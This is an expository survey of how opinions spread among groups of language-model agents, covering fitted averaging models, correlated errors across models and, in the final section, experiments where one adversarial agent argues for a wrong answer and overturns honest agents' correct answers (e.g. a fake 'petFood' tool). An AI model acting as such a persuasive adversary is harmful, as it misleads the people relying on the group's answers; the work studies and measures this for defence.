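Golub and Jackson's theorem, the rule for matching openness to accuracy and most of the defences against fixed agents assume that agents average opinions. Language models read messages and write replies rather than computing averages. The equations can still describe them if the opinions in those replies change roughly as an averaging agent's would.

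### Measuring opinions and fitting the equations

Testing this requires a number for every agent's opinion in every round. Abedini and colleagues gave their agents multiple-choice questions and asked each agent to state a probability for every option in each round. In other studies, the agents write ordinary messages, and a separate program scores each message on a scale from opposition to support.

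Researchers then look for the weights that best reproduce the recorded opinions. Suppose an agent started at 0.2, gives no weight to its current opinion and reads opinions that average 0.8. If it next states 0.7, then under the Friedkin-Johnsen formula $0.2\theta + 0.8(1-\theta) = 0.7$, so its stubbornness $\theta$ is 1/6. Over many rounds, real opinions rarely fit the formula exactly, so a program searches for the weights that minimise the squared differences between the predicted and stated opinions.

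The usual measure of fit is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the data that the formula accounts for. Its value can depend heavily on whether the data are the opinions or the changes in them. Suppose three agents move from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. A formula that predicts no movement has an $R^2$ of 0.96 for the opinions, because the agents are still far apart and in the same order. Its $R^2$ is 0 for the changes, which are what a theory of persuasion has to explain.

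### Studies that found a good fit

Abedini and colleagues fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen model to ten-round discussions among copies of six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The questions tested common sense and the choice of software tools. The $R^2$ for the opinions ranged from 0.85 to 0.98. When the researchers fitted only the first seven rounds and forecast the last three, it was between 0.77 and 0.97. The typical forecasting error ranged from about 5 to 18 percentage points, depending on the language model. Refitting the weights after each round improved the forecasts, so the weights probably shift a little during a discussion.

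These fits are to the agents' opinions rather than to changes in those opinions, and the task was fairly easy. Discussions usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, so predicting no further change might also have done well. Each group also contained an attacker that kept defending one wrong answer, which gave the other agents a fixed target to move towards.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, had groups of five identical agents discuss "What kind of person is Noah?", a topic on which models should have no settled view. Each agent started with an assigned stance, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and posted short messages for 20 rounds. A program trained on tweets scored the tone of the messages. The first two columns of figures show the fitted averages. The last column shows effective peer pull,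 the weight of other agents' opinions in an agent's final opinion, calculated from those averages using Abedini and colleagues' formula.

| Model | Persuadability | Weight on own current opinion, within the averaging | Effective peer pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
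| Mistral Large | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.97 |

All five models were very open to persuasion, with a stubbornness between 0.02 and 0.18. Some of that stubbornness may come from the set-up, because the researchers kept each agent's first message in its prompt in these runs. The estimates are also less certain than 20 rounds might suggest, because once five agents agree, almost any set of attention weights predicts the next round equally well.

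### Opinions that averaging cannot produce

Under both DeGroot's rule and the Friedkin-Johnsen model, agents update by averaging, so their opinions stay within the range of the initial ones. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, found that language models often leave this range. Three copies of a model diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms, and in each of five further rounds every agent reread its own answer and one neighbour's. In one run, the probability for the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose from about 0.60 to 0.93, well above any agent's starting value.

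Pokharel and Dantu explain this with a hidden anchor $b_i$, an opinion that keeps attracting agent $i$ whatever its neighbour says:

$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + \alpha\,\bigl(x_j(t)-x_i(t)\bigr) + \beta_i\,\bigl(b_i-x_i(t)\bigr).$$

Here $x_j$ is the neighbour's opinion, and $\alpha$ and $\beta_i$ are the strengths of the two pulls. If $b_i$ equals the agent's initial opinion, this is the Friedkin-Johnsen model. If $\beta_i = 0$, it is DeGroot's. They fitted all three versions to two runs of each case and predicted the changes in a third:

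| Model | Runs that left the initial range by more than 0.10 | $R^2$ for changes, DeGroot | $R^2$ for changes, Friedkin-Johnsen | $R^2$ for changes, hidden anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 77% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27% | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 |

The hidden anchor clearly improved the predictions only for Llama. For gpt-oss, it made them worse than assuming the average change every time. But the two classical models explained hardly any of the changes for any of the three language models, though they fit the opinions themselves much better. The evidence comes from ten cases and one task, and Pokharel and Dantu stress that they inferred the anchor from the language models' answers and did not find it inside the models.

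Moving outside the range of initial estimates can be reasonable. If three agents independently give the same diagnosis a probability of 0.6, and the odds were even beforehand, their combined evidence supports a probability of 0.77, whereas an averaging agent would stay at 0.6. But copies of one model that read the same symptoms are hardly independent, and moving outside the range didn't make Llama especially accurate. Its groups favoured the right diagnosis in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for the other two models.

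*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* tested where groups end up over a much longer discussion. Twenty agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash debated topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds, each with an assigned initial stance and instructions on how much weight to give itself and its neighbours. DeGroot's rule correctly predicted that disagreement would halve about every $\ln 2/(-\ln|\lambda_2|)$ rounds, where $\lambda_2$ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of these weights. It did not predict what the agents would agree on. Its forecasts of whether they would end up for, neutral or against were right 32% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Groups that started mostly in favour of Bitcoin could end up against it, while discussions of veganism drifted towards support for it.

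### The pull of a model's own view

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, compared several possible causes of such drift. Thirty copies of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3 argued about climate change, vaccines or gun control, again from assigned stances. In the full model, apart from an optional preference for like-minded neighbours, an agent's next opinion is

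$$z_i(t+1) = \lambda_{\text{self}}\,z_i(t) + \lambda_{\text{neigh}}\,\bar z_i(t) + \lambda_0\,z_i(0) + \lambda_b\,b,$$

where $\bar z_i$ is the average of its neighbours' opinions, $b$ is a built-in opinion that all copies share on the topic, and the four weights add up to 1.

Including $b$ reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%. Adding stubbornness or a preference for like-minded neighbours to DeGroot's rule made almost no difference. The weight on the initial opinion never exceeded 0.04, while the weight on the built-in opinion was between 0.17 and 0.37.

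Those weights leave the initial opinions with very little lasting influence. If averaging among neighbours leaves the group's mean $m$ roughly unchanged, $m$ settles where

$$m = \frac{\lambda_0\,m(0) + \lambda_b\,b}{\lambda_0+\lambda_b}.$$

With the fitted values, the initial opinions make up between 0% and 12% of the final average, depending on the model and topic. The group moves halfway to its final average in about one to four time steps.

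Some of this pull may come from the measurement. The researchers scored the instructions that assigned an agent's stance until it first posted, and then scored its posts. A general difference in style between instructions and posts would look like a pull towards $b$. Probine and colleagues caution that the term may combine training, prompts, typical phrasing and the scoring method.

Dhayalkar found a similar drift using the probabilities that a model gives to every possible two-digit answer, rather than scoring written replies. He gave the model a made-up chat history in which it had committed to an opinion, sent it a message reporting a peer's opinion, and then recorded its new opinion. He did this for 49 combinations of opinions, 45 claims and four styles of message. For comparison, he also measured how the models' opinions changed without a peer message.

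After a peer's message, an agent's new opinion fell outside the range between its previous opinion and the peer's in 22% to 68% of cases, depending on the model. For seven of the eight models, most of these moves were in the direction the model drifted when it received no message. Some updates moved away from the peer's opinion, which no set of positive weights can reproduce. In real groups of 12 agents, average belief in false claims ended at 0.14 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.79 for Gemma-3-4B. Changing the network while keeping the same model altered final belief in these claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model altered it by up to 0.82.

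The style of the messages mattered too. In simulations based on the measured updates, Qwen2.5-3B agents ended at an average belief of 0.30 when messages were assertive and 0.61 when they were hedged. A model with fixed attention weights cannot account for this difference. All eight language models are small, with at most 9 billion parameters, so the size of these effects may not carry over to the best models of late 2026.

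### How the findings could fit together

A weak pull towards a shared opinion would explain why DeGroot's rule predicts the speed of agreement but not the outcome. Suppose that

$$x(t+1) = (1-\lambda)\,W x(t) + \lambda b$$

for every agent. When one subtracts one agent's opinion from another's, $b$ drops out, so disagreement shrinks almost as it would without the pull. With $\lambda = 0.05$ and $|\lambda_2| = 0.8$, it halves every 2.5 rounds instead of every 3.1. Meanwhile the group's average keeps moving towards $b$. The initial opinions still have 90% of the weight after two rounds and 60% after ten, but less than 2% after 80. A short debate might thus look like ordinary averaging even if a longer one with the same agents would not.

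The origin of the initial opinions probably matters too. In Abedini and colleagues' experiments, the honest agents started from their own answers, so a pull towards the model's own view would be hard to distinguish from a pull towards the initial opinion. Agents with assigned stances on vaccines or Bitcoin start away from the model's view and can drift back to it, but on the topic of Noah they should have little to drift back to. This doesn't explain why Llama-3.1-70B left the range of its own initial diagnoses. Perhaps its first answers didn't yet reflect the view it would reach on reconsidering.

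If the account is right, the Friedkin-Johnsen equations still apply, but with $b$ in place of the initial opinions. When all agents share the same $b$ and it is wrong, rewiring the network or adding agents cannot correct it, and longer discussion only brings the group closer to it. Stubbornness would help only to the extent that it ties agents to evidence that is better than the language model's own view.

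### Setting persuadability on purpose

The simplest way to make an agent more or less persuadable is to tell it how open to be. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) used five instructions, ranging from telling agents that they were very open to other views to telling them that they held firmly to their own and seldom changed them. The agents discussed remote work, with opinions on a scale from −1 to 1.

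| Model | Chance of changing opinion, most open | Chance of changing opinion, most stubborn | Average change, most open | Average change, most stubborn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 64% | 33% | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 51% | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72% | 37% | 0.21 | 0.08 |

The instruction works, but imprecisely. Agents told that they rarely change their view still changed it a third to a half of the time. Agents' responses also weren't proportional to disagreement, although the equations assume they are. When the two opinions were as far apart as possible, agents changed theirs only 8% to 24% of the time, averaged over the five instructions.

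The same instruction can have very different effects on different models. In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025) wrote an agent's beliefs into its prompt and told it how open-minded to be, on a scale from 1 to 5. In debates about professional ethics, with every agent at the highest setting, between 31% and 47% of Phi-4 agents changed their belief, depending on the number of opponents, but at most 0.8% of GPT-4o-mini agents did. On MMLU questions, three opponents persuaded fewer agents than one did, whereas an agent that averages opinions would move further when more of them disagree with its own.

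Agents prompted to be more open-minded were more willing both to adopt the better-supported view and to abandon it. Such a prompt therefore changes how persuadable an agent is without making it more selective. Training can also change persuadability. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning made agents hold more firmly to their assigned opinions.

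In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) used a separate program, rather than the language model, to determine how far each agent's belief moves. The program stores the belief as a record of imaginary observations for and against a claim. One language model turns the belief into a message, and another reads the message and rates how strongly it supports the claim. The program then adds that rating to the listener's record as one observation.

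The size of the initial record, $\kappa$, sets the agent's stubbornness. Later observations lose 30% of their weight with each new message, so together they never count for more than $1/0.3 \approx 3.3$ observations. In the long run, an agent's initial opinion therefore has a weight of

$$\frac{\kappa}{\kappa + 3.3},$$

or about 83% at $\kappa = 16$, 23% at $\kappa = 1$ and 3% at $\kappa = 0.1$. Without this forgetting, the initial record's influence would fade, as it does for Zollman's scientists, and even groups with stubborn camps would reach consensus.

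Akbar and colleagues then tried to recover each agent's $\kappa$ from how its belief moved in response to the speakers' beliefs. Their estimates put seven levels of stubbornness in the correct order with all four models they tried, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but were somewhat low for the most stubborn agents. This shows that language can carry beliefs accurately enough for the equations to work, but not that the models would update this way by themselves, because the program did the updating.

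Very open agents were risky even under this control. Groups of 20 agents with $\kappa = 0.1$ discussed a fictional policy. Their average belief started at 0.50 and should have stayed close to that. It ended at 0.50 with GPT-5.4 and 0.44 with GPT-5.4-mini, but at 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama-4-Scout, whose group became almost certain without any evidence. A fictional policy has no true answer, but on a factual question the same drift could produce a confident false consensus.

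The cause was a small, consistent distortion when agents converted beliefs into text and back. Such distortions build up among open agents. A distortion of 0.01 per message would eventually shift a group with $\kappa = 0.1$ by about 0.33, but one with $\kappa = 16$ by only 0.002.

### Whether changed opinions change conduct

For agents that write code or do research, stated opinions matter mainly if they affect what the agents do. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuading agents on one subject affects their work on another. They argued with agents about a controversial issue, such as climate engineering, then gave them an unrelated task. Other agents had a neutral conversation of the same length or no conversation. The main experiments used GPT-4.1-nano, a small model.

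| Before the task | Time on web research | Websites visited | Time on coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra conversation | 83 s | 2.5 | 21 s |
| Neutral conversation | 61 s | 2.1 | 51 s |
| Persuasive conversation | 96 s | 2.4 | 25 s |

Agents spent 56% more time on research and visited 16% more websites after persuasion than after a neutral conversation. But agents that had been through persuasion behaved much like those that had no extra conversation, so the neutral conversation may have lowered both measures. Agents that changed their minds also behaved much like those that didn't, and the types of agent that were easiest to persuade didn't show reliably larger changes in behavior. The difference may have come from the conversation itself rather than from a change of opinion.

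Even when the researchers used no particular persuasive tactic, 52% of GPT-4.1-nano's stated opinions and 87% of Llama-3.1-8B's changed and stayed changed through eight unrelated questions. A changed answer is so weak evidence that another agent's argument persuaded the model. The experiment's tasks were also unrelated to the issue under discussion, so it doesn't show whether an agent persuaded that a particular repair is right will then make it.

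A better test would predict what a whole group does from measurements of single agents. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) did this for a simple action, sharing a political post. The researchers told Mistral 7B how many accounts it followed and how many of them had shared a post, then asked whether it would share the post too. They repeated this 200 times for each combination of the two numbers. An agent that saw 2 of 10 contacts share almost never shared the post itself. If it saw 20 of 100, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. A rule based on shares of attention would treat the two cases alike. Measurements that included the number of contacts correctly predicted how far posts spread among 1,000 agents, while those that ignored it did not. The agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers,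 which made prediction much easier than it would be in a debate.

For opinions, researchers could measure how a current language model responds to different numbers of peers, with and without reasons, and how its opinion drifts when it hears from no one. They would then use those measurements to predict the change in each round and the final outcome of discussions on new networks and from new initial opinions. The Friedkin-Johnsen model would have to predict these results better than two simple assumptions, that no agent changes its opinion and that every agent drifts to the language model's own view. If the discussions ended with a decision that the agents had to carry out, such as which repair to make to a program, the same experiment would show whether they act on their stated opinions.

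## Whether the agents' errors are independent

Golub and Jackson's theorem assumes that the agents' errors are independent and zero on average. That is a strong assumption for copies of one language model, and perhaps also for different models trained on much the same text.

### What shared errors cost

Take $N$ equally accurate agents whose errors have variance $\sigma^2$, and let $r$ be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their average opinion contains $N$ variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances of $r\sigma^2$ each:

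$$\frac{N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\,r\sigma^2}{N^2} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(N-1)r}{N}.$$

Setting this equal to $\sigma^2/N_{\text{eff}}$ gives the effective sample size:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}.$$

| Correlation | 10 agents | 100 agents | Any number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | under 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | under 5 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | under 2.5 |
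| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | under 1.43 |

Each agent's error on a question can be modelled as a part that all the agents share plus a part of its own, with $r$ as the shared part's fraction of the variance. Averaging removes only the agents' own parts, so the average of any number of agents is at most as accurate as the average of $1/r$ independent ones. If $r$ stays above zero as a network grows, the network cannot converge to the truth.

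Correlation also makes the choice of network and the level of openness matter less. With influence weights $s_i$, the variance is $\sigma^2\bigl[r + (1-r)\sum_i s_i^2\bigr]$. When errors are independent, a complete network of 101 agents has an effective sample size of 101, and a star of the same size has one of 8.5. At $r = 0.2$, these fall to 4.8 and 3.4. A stubbornness of 0.1 halved the accuracy of each agent in the complete network when errors were independent, but at $r = 0.2$ it lowers the effective sample size only from 4.8 to 4.6.

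Averaging does not reduce a bias that every agent shares. If agent $i$ starts at $\mu + b + e_i$, every final opinion is off by $b$ on average, because the weights on the initial opinions add up to 1. This holds for any network and any stubbornness. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. The three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points on average, so any weighted average of their forecasts is 7 to 14 points too high on average. An operator who has measured such a bias on past questions can subtract it.

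### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On questions with four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. On a second set, mostly with ten options, they did so 42% of the time, where random choice would give 13%. The overlap was larger for models from the same developer. It was also larger for more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. This may be partly because the questions that accurate models still miss have one especially tempting wrong answer.

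Voting works worst when agents give the same wrong answer, because scattered wrong answers seldom outnumber the right one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that erred on questions about Colombian law picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

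Other studies measure the correlation directly, by recording whether each model answered each question correctly. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on questions about common misconceptions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The table also includes Spiro's forecasts, for which the error is the forecast minus the outcome.

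| Study | Agents | Correlation | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | 10 copies of one model | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Begin and colleagues | 10 different models | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Kohli | 9 different models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Spiro | 3 different models | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Spiro's figure overstates how alike the models are, because part of every outcome is unforeseeable. For example, two perfect forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads have perfectly correlated errors. The other figures partly reflect the difficulty of the questions, since every model is more likely to get hard ones wrong. Kohli checked this by calculating how often a panel would be right if its members kept the same accuracy at each level of difficulty but otherwise erred independently. The calculation predicted 94%, but the panel scored 72%. A finer measure of difficulty explained 13% to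 34% of such gaps, depending on the dataset.

Unanimous agreement among the models was much weaker evidence than it would be among independent voters. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Ten people answering the same questions were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent people. The comparison with the models favours people, because other people's answers defined what was correct.

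Some of the correlation comes from training. Begin and colleagues compared two sizes of Tulu 3, an openly documented model, before and after direct preference optimisation. The correlation among copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the larger. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%, so the training improved the individual agent but reduced how much a group of copies could improve on it.

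Even an accurate $r$ can understate how often a large group fails together. Suppose every model fails on the same 5% of questions and independently misses a tenth of the rest. The correlation between two models' errors is only 0.31, but even a million models would all be wrong on 5% of the questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found such a pattern among 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on the same 5.2% of problems in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The best model got only 84% right, which is surprisingly low for this benchmark, so overly strict automatic marking may account for some of the shared failures.

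The question format also matters. When models had to write their own answers to 79 graduate-level science questions, they all got the same 10 wrong, but when they could choose among options, at least one model got each question right. Since most debate experiments use multiple-choice questions, they may make models' errors look more independent than they would be in open-ended work.

### How discussion removes diversity

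Agents that start out different can become alike by talking. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this convergence comes from the conversation. Each group consisted of 25 copies of a small Llama, Mistral or Qwen model, each given a role such as nurse or shop owner. Twelve agents started on each side of a contested topic, such as immigration or climate policy, and one started neutral. They exchanged messages for ten rounds, and a separate model scored each message's stance. For comparison, the same agents also spent ten rounds reading only their own previous messages.

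| What each agent read besides its own messages | Average loss of variance in opinions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% |
| About 6 others, mostly nearby on a ring | 70% |
| About 6 or 7 others, mostly in its own half of the group | 82% |
| All 24 others | 86% |

In 98 of 108 comparisons, the group ended with less variance than the same agents working alone. Nearly all of the drop in variance among isolated agents came in round 2. Only the first round's prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned stance, so the change in prompt may have caused part of that drop. The differences between networks are less certain, because the networks also differ in how many messages each agent reads.

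Agents that average their opinions also become more alike, so a loss of variance doesn't always mean a loss of accuracy. But averaging would have left these balanced groups near neutral. In 53 of the 108 groups, every agent that still had a stance ended on the same side, and in 21 of those all 25 agents ended at the same extreme. A pull towards the model's own view, like the one Probine and colleagues measured, can't fully explain this, because isolated agents became less extreme on average. The topics have no right answer, so the experiment doesn't show that discussion made any agent wrong. On a factual question, though, a similar shift towards the wrong answer would give all the agents the same error.

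Fadel and colleagues tried three remedies that work through prompts:

- Each agent wrote a private reply as well as a public one, and the prompt told it to lean on its own view.
- Agents read the others' arguments without names or near-duplicates, in two different orders, and changed their stance only if both orders moved them the same way. Agents that had stopped changing also had to answer a devil's advocate.
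- Each agent had to reason from a concern specific to its role.

Without a remedy, groups lost half their variance by round 2.8 on average. With a remedy, their public messages reached that point about one round later, between rounds 3.6 and 4.0. By round 10, 84 to 91 of the 108 groups had still lost at least half their variance, compared with 105 without a remedy. The second remedy preserved the most variance, leaving groups with twice as much at the end as untreated groups. A one-round delay matters little in a long discussion, but it could matter in a debate that ends after two revisions. An operator who wants independent opinions should in any case record them before the first exchange, because about two-thirds of the total loss had already occurred by round 2.

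### The best weights for correlated opinions

Razaq and Altafini (2025), in *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions*, work out how much influence each member of a human group should have when errors are correlated. If $\Sigma$ is the table of variances and covariances and $\mathbf 1$ a column of ones, the most accurate weights are

$$s^* = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1}{\mathbf 1^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1}.$$

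When all agents are equally accurate and the correlation between errors is the same for every pair, equal influence weights are still best, but the correlation reduces what the group gains from openness.

Unequal correlations between agents' errors change the best weights. In one of Razaq and Altafini's examples, two of three equally accurate agents always make the same error, while the third errs independently. The best weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so the first two together count as much as the third. By Baković and colleagues' formula, if all three are equally central, each of the first two should be twice as persuadable as the third. The same reasoning applies to a team with nine copies of one model and one copy of another. With Begin and colleagues' correlations and equal accuracy, the single copy should have about 34% of the influence instead of 10%.

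A large enough crowd of equally accurate members always beats a single expert if the members' errors are independent, but it may never do so if their errors are correlated. For example, if each member has an error variance of 1 and the expert has an error variance of 0.1, the average of eleven members with independent errors is more accurate than the expert. But if the members' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the error variance of their average cannot fall below 0.2, so the expert is more accurate than a crowd of any size.

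Sometimes the best weight is negative. Razaq and Altafini give an example in which agent 1 has an error variance of 2, agent 2 has one of 60, and their covariance is 10. Agent 2's error tends to be five times agent 1's and in the same direction, so comparing their opinions indicates which way agent 1 is wrong. The best weights are 1.19 for agent 1 and −0.19 for agent 2. If agent 1's estimate is 12 and agent 2's is 20, the best combined estimate is about 10.5, lower than either. Its variance is 0.48, compared with 2 for agent 1 alone and 20.5 for the plain average. Agents that only move towards what they hear cannot produce this estimate, so they do best by ignoring agent 2.

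Such weights require good estimates of the correlations. When Kohli weighted nine models this way, the panel recovered 21% of the accuracy it had lost to correlation on one benchmark, but did worse than a simple majority vote on another.

### Mixing models, roles and sources

In Begin and colleagues' data, different models' errors are somewhat more independent than those of copies of one model, but the effective sample size of 2.2 requires ten different models. At the same correlations, five copies each of two models would have an effective sample size of only about 1.75. Giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy, almost as large a drop as mixing models achieved. Raising the temperature, the setting that makes a model's answers more random, lowered the correlation to as little as 0.21, but accuracy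 fell from 71% to 62%.

Model family is a poor predictor of whether two models make different errors. In Kohli's panel, the correlation between models' errors was about 0.44 within the same family and 0.39 across families. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families and had a correlation of 0.60. A panel with only the best model from each of the seven families was worth 1.9 independent votes, fewer than the full panel of nine models was worth.

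Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation may achieve little. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $r$, both accept it with probability

$$p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two agents each have an error rate of 20% and their errors have a correlation of $r = 0.36$, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering $r$ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, whereas lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts from their internal activity and found the same drop in correlation, from 0.36 to 0.26, when they paired models from different families instead of the same family. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the researchers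 read the verdicts another way.

Mixing different models works best when they are similarly accurate. Chen tested every trio from a pool of 15 models and found that on hard questions the trio's vote scored 10 points lower on average than its best member, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. Among models of similar accuracy, a mixed group beat repeated answers from the best model by 2.7 points.

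An operator can detect some of the remaining shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. Two models that accept both claims share at least one error. For written verdicts, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the dataset. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

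These experiments varied the models, their prompts and their settings, but not the evidence they could consult. In theory, separate evidence should help much more. Ten agents whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 are worth 1.4 independent ones. If each agent also ran its own test, as accurate as its judgment and with an independent error, and averaged the two results, the group would be worth 4.8 independent agents without tests. Weighting the judgments and tests optimally would raise that to about 11. If all ten agents instead looked up the same source, and so shared its error, simple averaging would bring the group only to 2.3. The same would be true if they consulted ten web pages that all copied one press release.

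## Whether one agent can take over a population of language models

A single agent that never changes its opinion eventually wins over every agent that follows DeGroot's rule. Language models follow that rule only loosely, so we need experiments to find out whether one agent can win them over too. In groups of six, a single adversarial agent often made the others abandon right answers, especially when it was the only agent they heard from. In simulated populations of thousands, one agent rarely overturned an established convention, but a small minority of well-connected agents often did.

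### One adversary among six agents

Abedini and colleagues ran ten-round discussions among six agents. They gave one agent a randomly chosen wrong answer and told it to defend that answer as its own view. The other five were honest. The agents discussed 200 questions with five options each, half on common sense and half on choosing software tools.

In one discussion, copies of Gemini 3 Flash had to find a tool that could send a text message and check an account balance. All five honest agents initially chose the right tool, SMS_v2. The adversary, a leaf in a star network, argued that this name was a decoy and that the real messaging tool was called petFood. The hub accepted this in round 1, the other leaves followed in round 2, and the group remained unanimous until the end. A vote on the initial answers would have picked SMS_v2 by five to one, but stopping after the usual two revisions would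 not have helped.

Abedini and colleagues measure attack success on the questions that all honest agents get right at the end of a discussion without an adversary. Attack success is the share of honest agents' answers to these questions that start right and end wrong when the adversary takes part. If there are 80 such questions, five honest agents give 400 final answers, and an attack success of 0.33 means 132 of them changed from right to wrong.

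| Model | Adversary at the hub of a star | Adversary in a complete network | Adversary at a leaf of a star |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Without an adversary, the figure was at most 0.06 for five of the models and at most 0.14 for Ministral. For every model, the three positions rank as the equations predict, but the choice of model matters about as much as the position. In a complete network, one adversary overturned about two-thirds of the answers for Gemini 3 Flash and Ministral but only 9% for GPT-5 mini.

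The honest agents also had instructions about how agreeable and how persuasive to be. These are the averages over the six models:

| Honest agents | Hub | Complete network | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly agreeable, unpersuasive | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Highly agreeable, moderately persuasive | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Moderately agreeable, unpersuasive | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Moderately agreeable, moderately persuasive | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

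Less agreeable agents resisted better. But the prompt for high agreeableness told agents to shift their beliefs by 70–80% whenever a peer gave any reasoning at all, so the first two rows partly measure how well the models follow instructions. The moderate prompt told them to make a large change only if a peer exposed a real flaw in their reasoning. The rows for that prompt are a better guide to agents with sensible instructions, and in them an adversary at the hub still overturned about half of the answers.

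Telling an agent to argue for its own answer apparently also makes it stick to that answer. With the adversary at the hub, attack success among moderately agreeable agents fell from 0.58 to 0.43 when the honest agents were persuasive. The honest leaves hear only the adversary and cannot persuade one another, so the drop can't come from their competing with the adversary for the others' attention.

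In some groups, attacks were less successful when the honest agents were more agreeable. In complete networks, attack success against GPT-5 mini was about 0.03 when the honest agents were highly agreeable and 0.16 when they were moderately agreeable. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 0.05 and 0.14. The Friedkin-Johnsen equations predict the opposite, because making the other agents more open always increases a fixed agent's long-run influence. A likely reason for the difference is that the prompt told highly agreeable agents to move further when several peers agreed. In a complete network, most of an agent's peers are honest and start with the right answer, so an agent that follows the majority will usually keep it.

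Abedini and colleagues also varied group size from four to eight agents. Larger groups generally resisted the adversary better, but size helped least when the adversary was the hub, as the equations predict.

### Persuasive agents in debates

Other experiments found that adding agents gave less protection. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024), an adversary reduced the accuracy of individual agents in a debate by up to 30%, and adding agents or rounds made little difference. *When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026) tested an adversary that argued coherently and confidently for false answers. The adversary reduced the group's accuracy by 10–40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents or rounds did not reliably help, and neither did simple defensive prompts.

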